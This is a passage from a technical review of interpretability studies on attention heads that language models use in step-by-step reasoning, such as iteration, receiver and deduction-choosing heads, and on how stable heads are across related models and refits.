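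The two models differ in how many heads they need. In Gemma, removing one head (L29H4, counting from 0) cut the number of prompts with a correct next record from eight of ten to one of ten, and the number with a correct final count from all ten to one. Qwen still found the next record in at least nine of ten cases with 64 heads removed, but it got every final count wrong. When the researchers removed small groups of Qwen's heads, later heads attended more to the next record, which looks like the compensation seen in other ablation studies.

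#### Is this an iteration head?

At each written step, the targeted heads fetch the next unused input from natural text, as the second head of an iteration head does in a small model. It's less clear how they find it. An iteration head computes a position, but a model that has just written "Seoul" could instead find Seoul in the passage and look for the next record after it.

One experiment fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. Shan and colleagues used unnumbered lists and copied the model's internal vectors for item k over those for item k − 1. Qwen then continued with record k + 1 in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, skipping record k, which they hadn't listed. In control runs, Qwen never did this and Gemma did it twice. Shan and colleagues interpret the vectors as an internal counter, but they acknowledge that the copied vectors also contain the record itself.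 A model following the rule "after Seoul comes Beijing" would therefore behave the same way as one following "after item 4 comes item 5".

The written list carries the information needed for the final answer. When the researchers erased a model's internal vectors for the records in the passage after it had finished its list, accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. When they instead erased the vectors for the written reasoning, accuracy fell to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma.

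#### Training the two patterns from scratch

Shan and colleagues also trained two small transformers, each with four layers and 32 heads, to count three chosen characters in 256 shuffled characters of Shakespeare. One model answered directly and reached 21% accuracy. The other first listed each matching character after a separator and reached 95%. Broad heads formed in the first layer of the direct model, and targeted heads formed in the last layer of the listing model. The experiment shows that the form of the training answers influences which kind of head develops, though each result comes from a single training run. It doesn't show heads changing from broad to targeted, because the two models were trained separately.

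The listing model picked the right next character 68% of the time after the researchers removed its eight most targeted heads, a quarter of its total, compared with 77% after they removed control heads instead. That difference is small given how many heads they removed.

Another kind of head formed earlier in the listing model. The researchers call these heads "successor-like": from each listed character, they attend to the separator just before it. After 400 of 10,000 training steps, the strongest successor-like score was 0.27, while the strongest targeted score was still below 0.01. (Despite the name, these heads need not resemble the "successor heads" of earlier research, which promote the next number or weekday.)

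At the separator, the model looks up the character it is about to list, so the vector there may record where in the input it found that character. The character alone wouldn't identify the position, since "c" might occur three times. A successor-like head could attend back to the separator and carry this position forward to help find the next match. Removing the strongest such head at the listed characters cut the share of correct counts from 95% to 45%, compared with 79–94% for three other heads in its layer. This model therefore seems to use both heads that fetch the next input and heads that gather information from the last written step. The survey by Pan and colleagues describes the second kind.

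### Tracking objects without written steps

Without a chain of thought, a model might still update a state internally as it reads. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, mainly with CodeLlama 13B but also with Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 2B. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes, then describe objects being added, removed or moved between boxes. The model must then complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

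If the model updated the whole scene word by word, its internal vectors at the end of the prompt should encode every object's location. Tang and colleagues trained probes to read each object's location from the vector at the last token. For objects mentioned in the prompt, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% by chance. Probes that only classified whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time, against 50% by chance.

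The model might instead use successive layers to apply the changes to that one box in order. The box's earlier contents should then be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but the researchers found no such pattern. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel, only after identifying which box matters. Linear probes can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, so the negative results are less certain than the positive one.

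Heads do much of this gathering. The researchers traced this for an object that the prompt puts into a box and found a chain of four groups of heads. Early heads link the object to its box, middle-layer heads pass on the object's position in the text, and late heads attend to the object and raise its probability.

The model handles removal differently, marking a removed object with a signal that makes it a less likely answer for any box, not just the box it came from. This shortcut works on the original test, where each object occurs only once. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three new situations, and the table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object.

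| Situation | Question | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hat is in Box 3, but the prompt removes it from Box 0 | What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the prompt removes the one in Box 0 | What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The prompt removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the removal signal brought back the missing object in 59–74% of the failures in the first two situations, which supports the explanation. It worked less well for the peach, probably because the correct answer also depends on which operation came last. The larger model almost always got the peach right without help, so it must use the order of events in some way.

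A written chain of thought would avoid this problem. If the model wrote "Box 1 is empty, Box 0 holds a peach" after the last operation, it could answer from that sentence alone. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing steps would also help because the signal linking a removal to a particular box weakens as the prompt gets longer, and the steps shorten the stretch of text over which it must last. They didn't test chains of thought, so both explanations are plausible but unproven.

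Silent updating is also less necessary for this task than for the group problems. The answer is always an object named in the prompt, so the model can find and copy it, whereas the model usually has to compute a product of 20 rearrangements.

### Looped models

An iteration head passes its state to the next step as written text, which limits how much it can pass on at a time. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token can carry at most about 17 bits. By comparison, the residual stream at each position of the 8B model holds 4,096 numbers. Writing out the contents of seven boxes would take many tokens, and the model would have to run once for each token and later gather the information from all of them.

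Looped models avoid this by running the same block of layers several times before they write a token, so the state can stay in the residual stream. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small looped models to follow links around a shuffled ring of 16 nodes. A four-layer block that ran eight times learned the task in all five training runs. An ordinary 32-layer model never learned it with the same settings, but did in four of five runs with a lower learning rate.

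Probes showed that most looped models advanced about one link per pass if they had enough passes. A model with only four passes followed several links per pass. When the researchers replaced the model's internal state with one from a prompt that started at a different node, the model finished the walk from that node, so it was using that state.

Training seems to favour this step-by-step method in looped models even when a faster one exists. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) proves that a single layer with two heads can combine n group elements in about log₂ n passes, or five for 32 elements. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* that looped models trained on such problems solve a fixed number of elements per pass, roughly the training length divided by the number of passes. A model trained on 32 elements with eight passes would solve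 about four per pass. Ordinary transformers learned to combine the elements in parallel.

Less is known about the heads in these models. Since the weights are the same on every pass, one head could in principle do a different job each time. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, looked for this in eight pretrained looped models. They summarised where each head attends with eight statistics and calculated

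movement ratio = how far a head's statistics move between passes ÷ how far apart different heads are

A ratio near 0 means a head keeps its role, and a ratio near 1 means it has no stable role. The ratios ranged from 0.02 to 0.44, and about half of the movement was a drift that all the heads shared. The researchers measured only the last layer of each loop.

A head could keep the same role and still read from a different place on each pass, as an iteration head does when it fetches the next input at each step. In Ouro-1.4B, one of the eight models, attention to the words that contained the answer rose 16-fold within two passes. However, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that many looped models settle into a repeating cycle with a fixed attention pattern in each layer. Once a model settles, a head reads from the same places on every pass, so it could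 step through the input only before then.

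## Which heads pretrained models need for step-by-step reasoning

No study published by December 2026 appears to have found an iteration head in a pretrained language model. The direct evidence for these heads comes from the small transformers that Cabannes and colleagues trained. Several studies have found other heads that pretrained models need when they reason in steps. It is less clear whether those other heads are specific to reasoning, since a model that can't process its prompt properly will also reason badly.

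Pan and colleagues include iteration heads in their survey of large language models, but they cite the 2024 finding from small transformers. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) mention "iteration or receiver heads" together, but the receiver heads they found in reasoning models work differently from iteration heads.

### What would count as finding one

The targeted heads that Shan and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B are the closest match so far to iteration heads. Both kinds of head fetch the next unused input, but the targeted heads may find it by matching text instead of computing its position.

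A list with repeated items could help show whether a head tracks positions or searches for matching text. Suppose a model has to write only the running totals of 4, 4, 4, 9, which are 4, 8, 12 and 21. After it writes 8, it needs the third 4. Searching for matching text won't help, because 8 isn't in the list and the three 4s look identical. If a head attended to the third 4 at this step and to the 9 at the next, it would probably be tracking positions. Researchers could then block that attention and check whether the next total is wrong, as Cabannes and colleagues did in their small models.

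A model's solution typically restates each number, as in "8 + 4 = 12", so the model can take both the old total and the new number from the text it has just written. It has to go back to the question only when it restates a number. An iteration head in a pretrained model might therefore be active at only a few tokens in each step, and averaging its activity over the whole solution could hide it.

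A pretrained model also has to carry its state forward if that state is longer than one token. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) describes a "copy head" in Qwen3-8B that seems to do this. On one logic problem, the model derives "Gary is round" and then adds it to a written list of known facts. As the model copies the phrase, the head attends to the matching words in the original. This head is closer to the one in the survey by Pan and colleagues than to an iteration head, because it reads from the model's own text. The attention pattern alone doesn't show whether the model needs the head.

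### Patching written reasoning into a direct answer

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) looked for heads that carry information from written steps to the final answer. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with 336 heads, and 32 problems from SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. Each prompt began with one solved example, which either showed its working or gave only the answer. Both kinds used the phrase "The answer is", so the researchers could compare the two runs at the same point.

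Their procedure was:

1. Run the model with the worked example and record every head's output at every token of its written solution.
2. Run it with the answer-only example. Just after "The answer is", replace one head's output with an output that the same head produced during the written solution.
3. Repeat this for every head and every token of the solution, then average the results over tokens with the same part of speech, such as nouns or numbers.
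4. Take the three best heads for each part of speech and patch them all in together.

They judged the patches in two ways. One measure uses the margin M, which is the right answer's logit minus the highest logit of any other token:

recovery = (M after patching − M without steps) ÷ (M with steps − M without steps)

If the margin is −1 without steps, 3 with steps and 1 after patching, the recovery is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The other measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. It is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and 0.693 if they don't overlap at all.

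Patching one head at a time did not move the output meaningfully towards that of the run with written steps. Patching the chosen heads together, about 12 per problem, lowered the average divergence from 0.387 to 0.242, while patching heads with random numbers gave 0.402. Patching in outputs from the solution to a different problem also lowered the divergence, but by less, so the heads seem to carry something besides the numbers and names in a particular problem.

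#### Switching the heads off

Dura and colleagues then zeroed the chosen heads while the model answered with written steps, directly, or when given only the sum. They also zeroed heads picked by patching in random numbers, and heads picked at random. The table shows how many of the 32 problems the model got right.

| Heads switched off | With written steps | Direct answer | Bare sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
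| None | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Chosen by divergence | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Chosen by recovery | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Picked using random numbers, by divergence | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Picked using random numbers, by recovery | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Random | 12 | 5 | 11 |

With written steps, removing the heads chosen by divergence lowered accuracy from 65.6% to zero, while removing random heads lowered it to 37.5%. The test had only 32 problems, but this gap is unlikely to be chance. The model solved 12 problems with the random heads removed that it failed with the chosen heads removed, and the reverse never happened. If both sets of heads mattered equally, a split that uneven would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)¹², or about 1 in 2,000.

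The comparison with heads picked using random numbers is much weaker. The split there is four to none, which would happen by chance about 1 time in 8. Those heads might be sensitive to any disturbance, and 32 problems are too few to rule out that the same is true of the chosen heads. They are also too few to estimate the damage precisely. The 12 correct answers without random heads are compatible with a true accuracy from about 23% to 55%.

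Another limitation is that the researchers chose a separate set of heads for each problem and then tested it on that same problem. Across all 32 problems, the sets chosen by divergence include 94 different heads, more than a quarter of the model's heads. L14H10 was in 21 of the 32 sets, so the choice wasn't arbitrary, but the result doesn't identify one fixed group of 12 heads on which written reasoning depends. About 70% of the chosen heads were in the middle third of the layers, and the random heads did not have to match that proportion.

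#### Why direct answers suffer too

The chosen heads clearly do more than support written steps. Without them, the model solved only 3 or 4 bare sums and direct questions instead of 10 or 11. The contrast is fairly clear on the sums, where removing random heads did not change the total, but on direct questions, removing the chosen heads did hardly more damage than removing random ones.

The mistakes also suggest that these heads help the model tell the example from the question, produce numbers and finish an answer. Given "28.0 − 15.0 =", the model without these heads answered 28.0, copying the first number. In a problem about floor tiles, it kept writing that 2 feet times 12 feet is 24 feet and never reached "The answer is". In another, about nails and planks, it gave John 24 planks to divide among 6 friends, mixing in the numbers from the solved example about cookies.

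Step-by-step and direct answers probably depend on some of the same heads. Pan and colleagues describe evidence that models often work towards a direct answer while writing out the steps, and that the two routes meet in later layers. A head near where they meet would matter for both.

This experiment was also unlikely to find an iteration head, because its patches change only the first token of the final answer, and an iteration head acts earlier, each time the model needs another input.

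### Receiver heads

Long chains of thought contain some sentences that later sentences keep referring back to. Bogdan and colleagues looked for heads that attend to such sentences in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 1,920 heads. DeepSeek made this model by training a Qwen model on the output of its R1 reasoning model. They collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten hard competition problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

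For each head, they averaged its attention from every sentence to every earlier one. They then calculated how much attention each sentence received from all sentences at least four places later. A head that keeps returning to a few sentences will give them very high scores and the rest very low ones. Kurtosis measures this:

kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ ÷ variance²

where x is a sentence's score. Suppose one head gives nine sentences a score of 0.01 and a tenth sentence 0.11. The mean is 0.02 and the kurtosis is 8.1. Another head gives five sentences 0.01 and five 0.03. It has the same mean, but a kurtosis of only 1. Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads.

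The same heads tended to score highly on different problems. Heads' kurtosis on one half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their kurtosis on the other half. Receiver heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their sentence scores. But randomly chosen heads reached 0.45, which suggests that much of this similarity isn't specific to receiver heads.

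The sentences that received the most attention were mostly plans, expressions of doubt and checks, such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier", while calculations received little. To test whether the high-attention sentences matter, the researchers repeatedly restarted the solution from a given sentence, with and without that sentence, and measured how often later sentences changed. A sentence's effect on later ones correlated only weakly (0.22) with the attention it got from receiver heads. A sentence's position in the solution also affects its attention score, which makes the correlation harder to interpret.

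#### Removing them

Bogdan and colleagues ran the ablation on 32 problems that the model solved between 10% and 90% of the time, with 16 runs per problem. They compared receiver heads with other heads from the same layers, which matters because receiver heads are more common in this model's late layers.

| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
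| 0 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 (13%) | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 (27%) | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 receiver heads or 128 comparison heads made no significant difference. With 512 heads removed, the gap between the two groups was about 10 points (p = 0.02). This gap may be slightly underestimated, because a few late layers had so many receiver heads that the researchers had to also include some of them in the comparison group.

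Still, most of the damage at that size comes from removing so many heads, a quarter of the model's total. Removing that many other heads lowers the score by 27 points, and removing receiver heads instead lowers it by another 10. Removing just five maths heads from Llama 3.1 8B did comparable damage, but Bair and colleagues chose those heads for the damage their removal causes, whereas Bogdan and colleagues chose receiver heads for their attention patterns.

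Kurtosis would also be a poor way to search for an iteration head. The head that fetches inputs moves to the next input at each step, so over a whole solution it gives each input about the same amount of attention, and its kurtosis would be low. The head that finds the end-of-input marker would have high kurtosis, but so would any head that uses an attention sink.

### What training for reasoning changes

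Training a model to reason might create receiver heads, or the original model might already have them. Bogdan and colleagues gave the same solutions to the reasoning model and the ordinary Qwen model and compared the results. The top-ranked sentences received up to 1.8 times as much attention from the top 16 heads in the reasoning model as in the ordinary one. However, they found no such difference for a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained in the same way. They call their conclusion "somewhat tenuous", which seems right because only one of the two comparisons supports it.

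*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) also compares models before and after they learn to reason, and argues that new specialised heads emerge during this training. It finds that distillation and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written solutions, mostly add heads that stay important. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, involves fewer heads, some of which are important only temporarily. Models that let users turn thinking on or off don't seem to have a separate group of thinking heads. They use a wider range of heads when thinking is off.

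If this is right, the heads a model needs may depend on how it learned to reason as well as on the task. But a head can also become more important because the model writes longer solutions, even if the head's job hasn't changed. For example, a head that finds facts in the question is used far more in a 4,000-token solution than in a one-word answer.

Ablation results on some reasoning tests are also hard to interpret because the tests are small. The maths competition AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a rise or fall of 6.7 percentage points after removing a few heads is a difference of two problems, which could easily be due to chance.

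### Composition-oriented and preservation-oriented heads

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, studied how the activity of attention heads varies together, rather than where the heads attend. They had models answer ten GSM8K questions and recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token, which gives one series of numbers per head. For each pair of heads, they measured how much information the two series contain about their own next values and divided that information into parts.

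Suppose one series provides 0.3 bits of information about the next value, another provides 0.2, and both together provide 0.6. The method counts the smaller amount, 0.2, as shared. Another 0.1 comes only from the first series, and the remaining 0.3 comes only from combining the two.

The full calculation makes the same division at the next token too. A pair gets a high composition score if the information that requires both heads still requires both at the next token. It gets a high preservation score if shared information stays shared. The overall score is

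orientation = average composition score − average preservation score

where the averages cover a head's pairs with all other heads. Zhang and colleagues call heads with high values composition-oriented and heads with low values preservation-oriented. In Qwen3-8B, the composition-oriented heads were mostly in the middle layers.

The researchers then removed heads one after another and tracked accuracy on GSM8K. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell most when they started with the most composition-oriented heads, less when they removed heads in random order, and least when they started with the most preservation-oriented heads. The three removal orders ranked the same way in three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B. So the score predicts which heads matter most for solving maths problems, even though it comes from only ten questions.

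Removing composition-oriented heads first means removing mostly middle-layer heads, and the random order didn't control for this. Middle-layer heads might matter more whatever their score, so the result doesn't show that composition-oriented heads are important because they combine information. Bogdan and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the layers.

The score also discards most of what a head does. A head that fetches a 4 and one that fetches a 9 could have output vectors of equal length but different directions. An iteration head might produce an almost constant series while bringing in a different input at each step.

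A separate experiment supports the view that middle layers represent abstract patterns. Zhang and colleagues wrote sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same pattern in different words. They trained simple classifiers on one set of words to recognise the pattern from what a single layer adds to the residual stream, then tested them on the other set. The classifiers did best in the middle layers, where the last word was harder to identify. This agrees with what Yang and colleagues found about abstract roles in Llama 3 70B, but the experiment tested whole layers, including their MLPs, so it doesn't isolate the heads that the orientation score picks out.

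### Heads for choosing the next deduction

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, come closest to studying individual reasoning steps. Their puzzles give a model some facts and rules, for example:

- A and C are true.
- Rule 1: if A, then B.
- Rule 2: if B and C, then D.

The model has to write out each deduction. It starts with the known facts {A, C}, applies Rule 1 to A to get B, and writes the new list {A, C, B}. It then applies Rule 2 to B and C to get D. The list of known facts is a running state, much like in an iterative task. But the inputs don't come in a fixed order, so the model has to choose the next rule instead of moving on to the next item.

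Nguyen and colleagues first checked which tokens the models were least sure about. Most were choices of one of three kinds: which fact to use, whether to add another fact or stop, and which rule to apply. They then made pairs of prompts that differ in one fact or rule, so that a different token becomes correct at one of these points. By patching heads from one prompt to the other, they could separate two groups:

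- Reading heads carry the relevant information when the researchers patch them at the fact or rule that changed.
- Decision heads carry it when the researchers patch them just before the model makes its choice.

In all five models tested, the reading heads were in earlier layers than the decision heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single decision head restored over 30% of the original preference for the right rule. The top 30 decision heads, about 3% of the model's heads, restored nearly all of the preference for choosing a fact or a rule, and 60–85% for deciding whether to stop. These 30 heads were tested on different puzzles from those used to choose them.

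The top reading heads usually restored much less. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that many heads read the same facts and rules, so the others act as backups when a few are missing.

#### Removing each group

For each kind of choice, they zeroed the top five reading heads and top five decision heads, or eight of each in Microsoft's Phi-4. This removes about 1% of a model's heads for one kind of choice and about 3% for all three. The table shows the percentage of steps that four of the models got right on the letter puzzles.

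| Model | Without fact heads | Without stopping heads | Without rule heads | Without all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.4% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.3% | 32.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% | 6.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4 | 36.3% | 60.5% | 8.4% | 0.0% |

The intact Llama and Qwen3-8B models get roughly 50% and 65% of steps right. Removing 3% of heads at random does far less damage, even when the heads come from the same layers. The rule heads matter most in every model. Without them, three of the four models produce almost no correct steps.

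The heads also matter on puzzles written in ordinary sentences. Without the three groups of heads, accuracy fell to between 33% and 41% on ProofWriter, a logic test with three possible answers, where random guessing would get 33%. On ProntoQA, a true-or-false test, Phi-4 scored 35% and the other three models scored almost zero. Random guessing would get 50%, so these scores must partly reflect a failure to give any usable answer. Llama, for example, kept writing until it reached the length limit.

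To check whether the models had only lost the format, the researchers counted answers in which every line had the right structure. On the letter puzzles, Llama, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 kept this structure at least 89% of the time, but almost none of their steps were correct. Qwen3-4B kept it only 9% of the time, so its collapse is weaker evidence about reasoning.

### Reasoning heads or reading heads

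One of Phi-4's wrong solutions suggests what it lost without the three groups of heads. The problem says that Rex is a jompus, an invented kind of creature, and that each numpus is fruity. Phi-4 wrongly used the rule about numpuses to conclude that Rex is a numpus, then correctly added "numpus" to its list of known facts. Other heads apparently still copied the conclusion into the list, so choosing a deduction and carrying the state forward may depend on different heads. This is only one solution, but the distinction would be useful in the search for an iteration head.

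The example also shows that the model could still read its own latest conclusion, although it misused the rules in the prompt. On a ProofWriter problem written in ordinary sentences, the same ablation left the model unable to use any of the information in the problem. Both failures could happen because the model can't reason, or because it can't find the right line in a list of rules.

In Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, removing the heads for one kind of choice lowered MMLU scores about as much as removing random heads. On the letter puzzles, however, removing the rule heads cut Qwen3-8B's score to 0.6%. This contrast is limited evidence that some heads are specific to a kind of reasoning, but it is the strongest in any of these studies.

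In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B, removing one group did more harm on MMLU, especially when it was the rule heads. This is possibly because both tasks involve matching content to a label, since a model writes a number to choose a rule and a letter to answer an MMLU question. Removing all three groups did more damage on MMLU, but still less than on the logic tests. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that losing the reading heads from all three groups leaves too few backups for reading the context. Zeroing many heads may also have pushed the models into unfamiliar states.

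MMLU isn't an ideal comparison, even in the models that did well on it. Most of its questions are short and need one answer, while the logic puzzles require the model to search a long list repeatedly. Masking retrieval heads also hurts a model's written reasoning much more than its direct answers. So even in models with good MMLU scores, the rule heads could still be ordinary search heads that MMLU hardly uses.

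A better control would keep the same list of rules but remove the deduction, for example by asking the model to copy out Rule 7 or find the rule that begins "if B". If the model without its rule heads could still do this reliably but couldn't choose the next deduction, those heads would be doing more than reading. If it failed at both, they would be better described as heads for finding items in a list.

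The evidence that the other groups of heads play a special role in reasoning is weaker. The heads that Dura and colleagues chose also matter for bare sums, which involve no story to understand and no written solution to follow. Bogdan and colleagues removed receiver heads only on maths problems, and Zhang and colleagues tracked the loss of composition-oriented heads only on GSM8K. Those experiments show that the heads help a model reach correct answers, but the same heads might matter just as much for summarising an article or answering a question about a story.

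## Whether the same heads turn up in other models

The maths heads in Llama 3.1 8B and the rule heads in Qwen3-8B are findings about single models. L16H21, for instance, tends to attend to the first number in a sum. A reader might expect three different things of another model:

- Its own L16H21 also attends to the first number.
- Some head about halfway through its layers does.
- Some head does, in whatever layer.

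Each claim implies the next, but evidence for the last does not support the first. Researchers who call a circuit "universal" usually mean the last claim, whereas "universal heads" are heads whose removal breaks a whole model. Trott (2025) makes finer distinctions in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Two circuits can correspond in what they do, where they are, when they appear during training, how they connect to other parts, and which region of weight space they occupy. Trott treats shared function as the minimum.

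### Why head numbers are arbitrary

A layer adds up its heads' outputs, so swapping all four matrices of head 3 with those of head 7 would leave the model's answers exactly the same. A layer of 32 independent heads can be numbered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways without changing its output. Grouped-query attention reduces this to about 4 × 10¹⁵ in Llama 3.1 8B, because heads that share keys and values have to stay together.

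Layers can't be swapped as freely as heads within the same layer. A head in layer 10 can use layer 9's output, so moving it to another layer would change the computation. A head's depth can therefore be meaningful even though its number within the layer has no meaning.

When two models start from different random weights, there is no reason to expect the same head to do the same job in both. A match is likely only if one model started from the other's weights. Bair and colleagues report an apparent exception in the Llama models, whose universal heads are all at or near the end of their layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, the universal head is the last of 24. Shared weights may explain this, because Meta has said that it started the 1B and 3B models from pruned versions of the 8B one, and the heads may have kept their positions. The universal heads in the Qwen models, L0H3 and L0H27, don't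 follow this pattern.

### Models derived from the same base

Wu and colleagues tested the strongest claim by correlating heads' retrieval scores between pairs of models.

| Pair of models | Related? | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B and a version trained on longer texts | yes | 0.84 |
| Qwen1.5 14B and its chat version | yes | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B | probably | 0.91 |
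| Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B | no | 0.001 |
| Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 14B | no | −0.022 |
| Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 14B | no | 0.038 |

In related models, heads with the same number do the same job. Further training mostly doesn't change which heads are retrieval heads, although training for reasoning may make other heads important. Mixtral has several MLPs in each layer where Mistral has one, and Wu and colleagues presume that Mixtral's developers built it from a Mistral model. The correlation of 0.91 between the two models' retrieval heads would be hard to explain otherwise.

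The comparisons with Qwen are harder to interpret. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, but Qwen1.5 14B has 40 layers of 40 heads. Wu and colleagues don't explain how they matched 1,024 heads with 1,600. They also call the measure a Spearman correlation in one place and a Pearson correlation in another, and the two can give different results when so many heads score zero. The Llama–Mistral comparison doesn't require matching different numbers of heads, and its correlation is still almost exactly zero.

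Renumbering the heads would, by itself, also produce a correlation near zero. Suppose a model has one retrieval head among 1,024, and someone makes a copy in which that head has a different number. The two models compute the same thing, but the correlation between them is −1/1,023, or about −0.001.

The low correlation between Llama and Mistral is evidence against tight clustering of retrieval heads in the same few layers, but not against a broad similarity in depth. Suppose two models each have 40 equally strong retrieval heads, placed at random within the same eight layers. A rough calculation gives a correlation of about 0.12. If the heads were spread over the same 16 layers instead, the correlation would be only 0.04, which chance variation among 1,024 heads could easily hide.

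The strongest heads fit that broader similarity. Wu and colleagues list nine for the long-context version of Llama 2 7B, in layers 6 to 19, and nine for Yi 6B, in layers 11 to 23. Both models have 32 layers, but no combination of layer and head number appears on both lists. The weakest claim has the best support, since every model they tested had retrieval heads.

### Refits of the same model

A refit is a model trained again with the same design and data from a different random start. Comparing refits shows how much about a model depends on chance alone. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared refits of 26 designs. Twenty-four designs combined 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, and used one of two training methods. Each of these had 50 refits. The other two designs were versions of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers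 and five refits each. In total there were 1,210 models, each with at most 124 million parameters.

Because head numbers are arbitrary, the researchers looked for each head's best match in the same layer of every other refit:

similarity(i, j) = average over prompts of cos(Aᵢ, Bⱼ)

stability(i) = average over the other refits of the highest similarity(i, j)

Aᵢ is head i's full table of attention weights on one prompt, flattened into a vector, and Bⱼ is the same for head j in the other refit. The cosine is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so identical tables score 1.

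In the following made-up example, the prompt has three tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so it adds a weight of 1 to every list.

| Head | Token 2's attention to tokens 1–2 | Token 3's attention to tokens 1–3 | Similarity to chosen head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen head | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | – |
| Refit 1, head 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.67 |
| Refit 1, head 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.98 |

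The chosen head attends to the previous token, and its best match is head 1, with a score of 0.98. If the chosen head's best match in a second refit scored 0.70, its stability would be the average of the two scores, (0.98 + 0.70) ÷ 2 = 0.84.

#### Where heads are stable

In an eight-layer model with MLPs and eight heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, and was higher again in the last layers. In all the 8- and 12-layer designs, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. These results compare one chosen refit of each design with the others, so a different choice might give somewhat different numbers.

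The researchers also let each head match a head in any layer. This raised stability only slightly, and most of the best matches were still in the same layer, though matches in neighbouring layers were more common in the middle of the model. This supports the claim that matching heads sit at similar depths, at least for small models that differ only in their random start.

Stability also depends on the training method. Layers with larger query weights tended to have less stable heads. The correlation was negative in all 18 designs with at least four layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Bali and colleagues therefore compared the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which adds weight decay, meaning that it shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. AdamW clearly improved stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the models without MLPs, while perplexity hardly changed.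 Developers of large models commonly use AdamW, so the results with weight decay are probably more relevant.

#### Whether unstable heads matter

Heads that vary between refits can still be important. Bali and colleagues zeroed each head of one refit in turn, measured the change in perplexity, and correlated that change with the head's stability within each layer. In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to be the more important ones in their layer.

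The evidence for this is weak. The correlations were small and noisy, and in a layer with eight heads a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level. The result depends on a trend across layers.

The residual stream was more similar between refits than the heads were, which could explain how models with different heads make similar predictions. But the measure used for the streams ignores rotations of the vectors, so the stream and head scores aren't on the same scale.

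#### Whether attention sinks inflate the scores

In the example above, head 0 scores 0.67 although it only ever attends to the first token, as a sink head would. The measure of Bali and colleagues includes attention to the first token, and their models' default settings add a start marker to each prompt. Suppose two heads both give the first token a share w of their attention, and each gives the rest to one other token, never the same one. For a long prompt, their similarity is about

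w² ÷ (w² + (1 − w)²)

The value is 0.5 when w = 0.5 and 0.94 when w = 0.8, so two heads could look almost identical even if they never attend to the same word.

Sinks might explain some of the stability in the late layers. The researchers found that heads within an early or late layer resemble each other, while those in the middle are more distinct. Heads in a layer full of sinks would also resemble each other, and each would have a close match in any refit. Choosing the best of 8 or 16 candidates raises the score further. Several heads can also share the same match, so even a stability of 1.0 doesn't show that the heads match one to one.

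The value of 0.70 in the fifth layer is, if anything, too high. The size of the dip is less certain, because attention sinks could be raising the scores in the surrounding layers.

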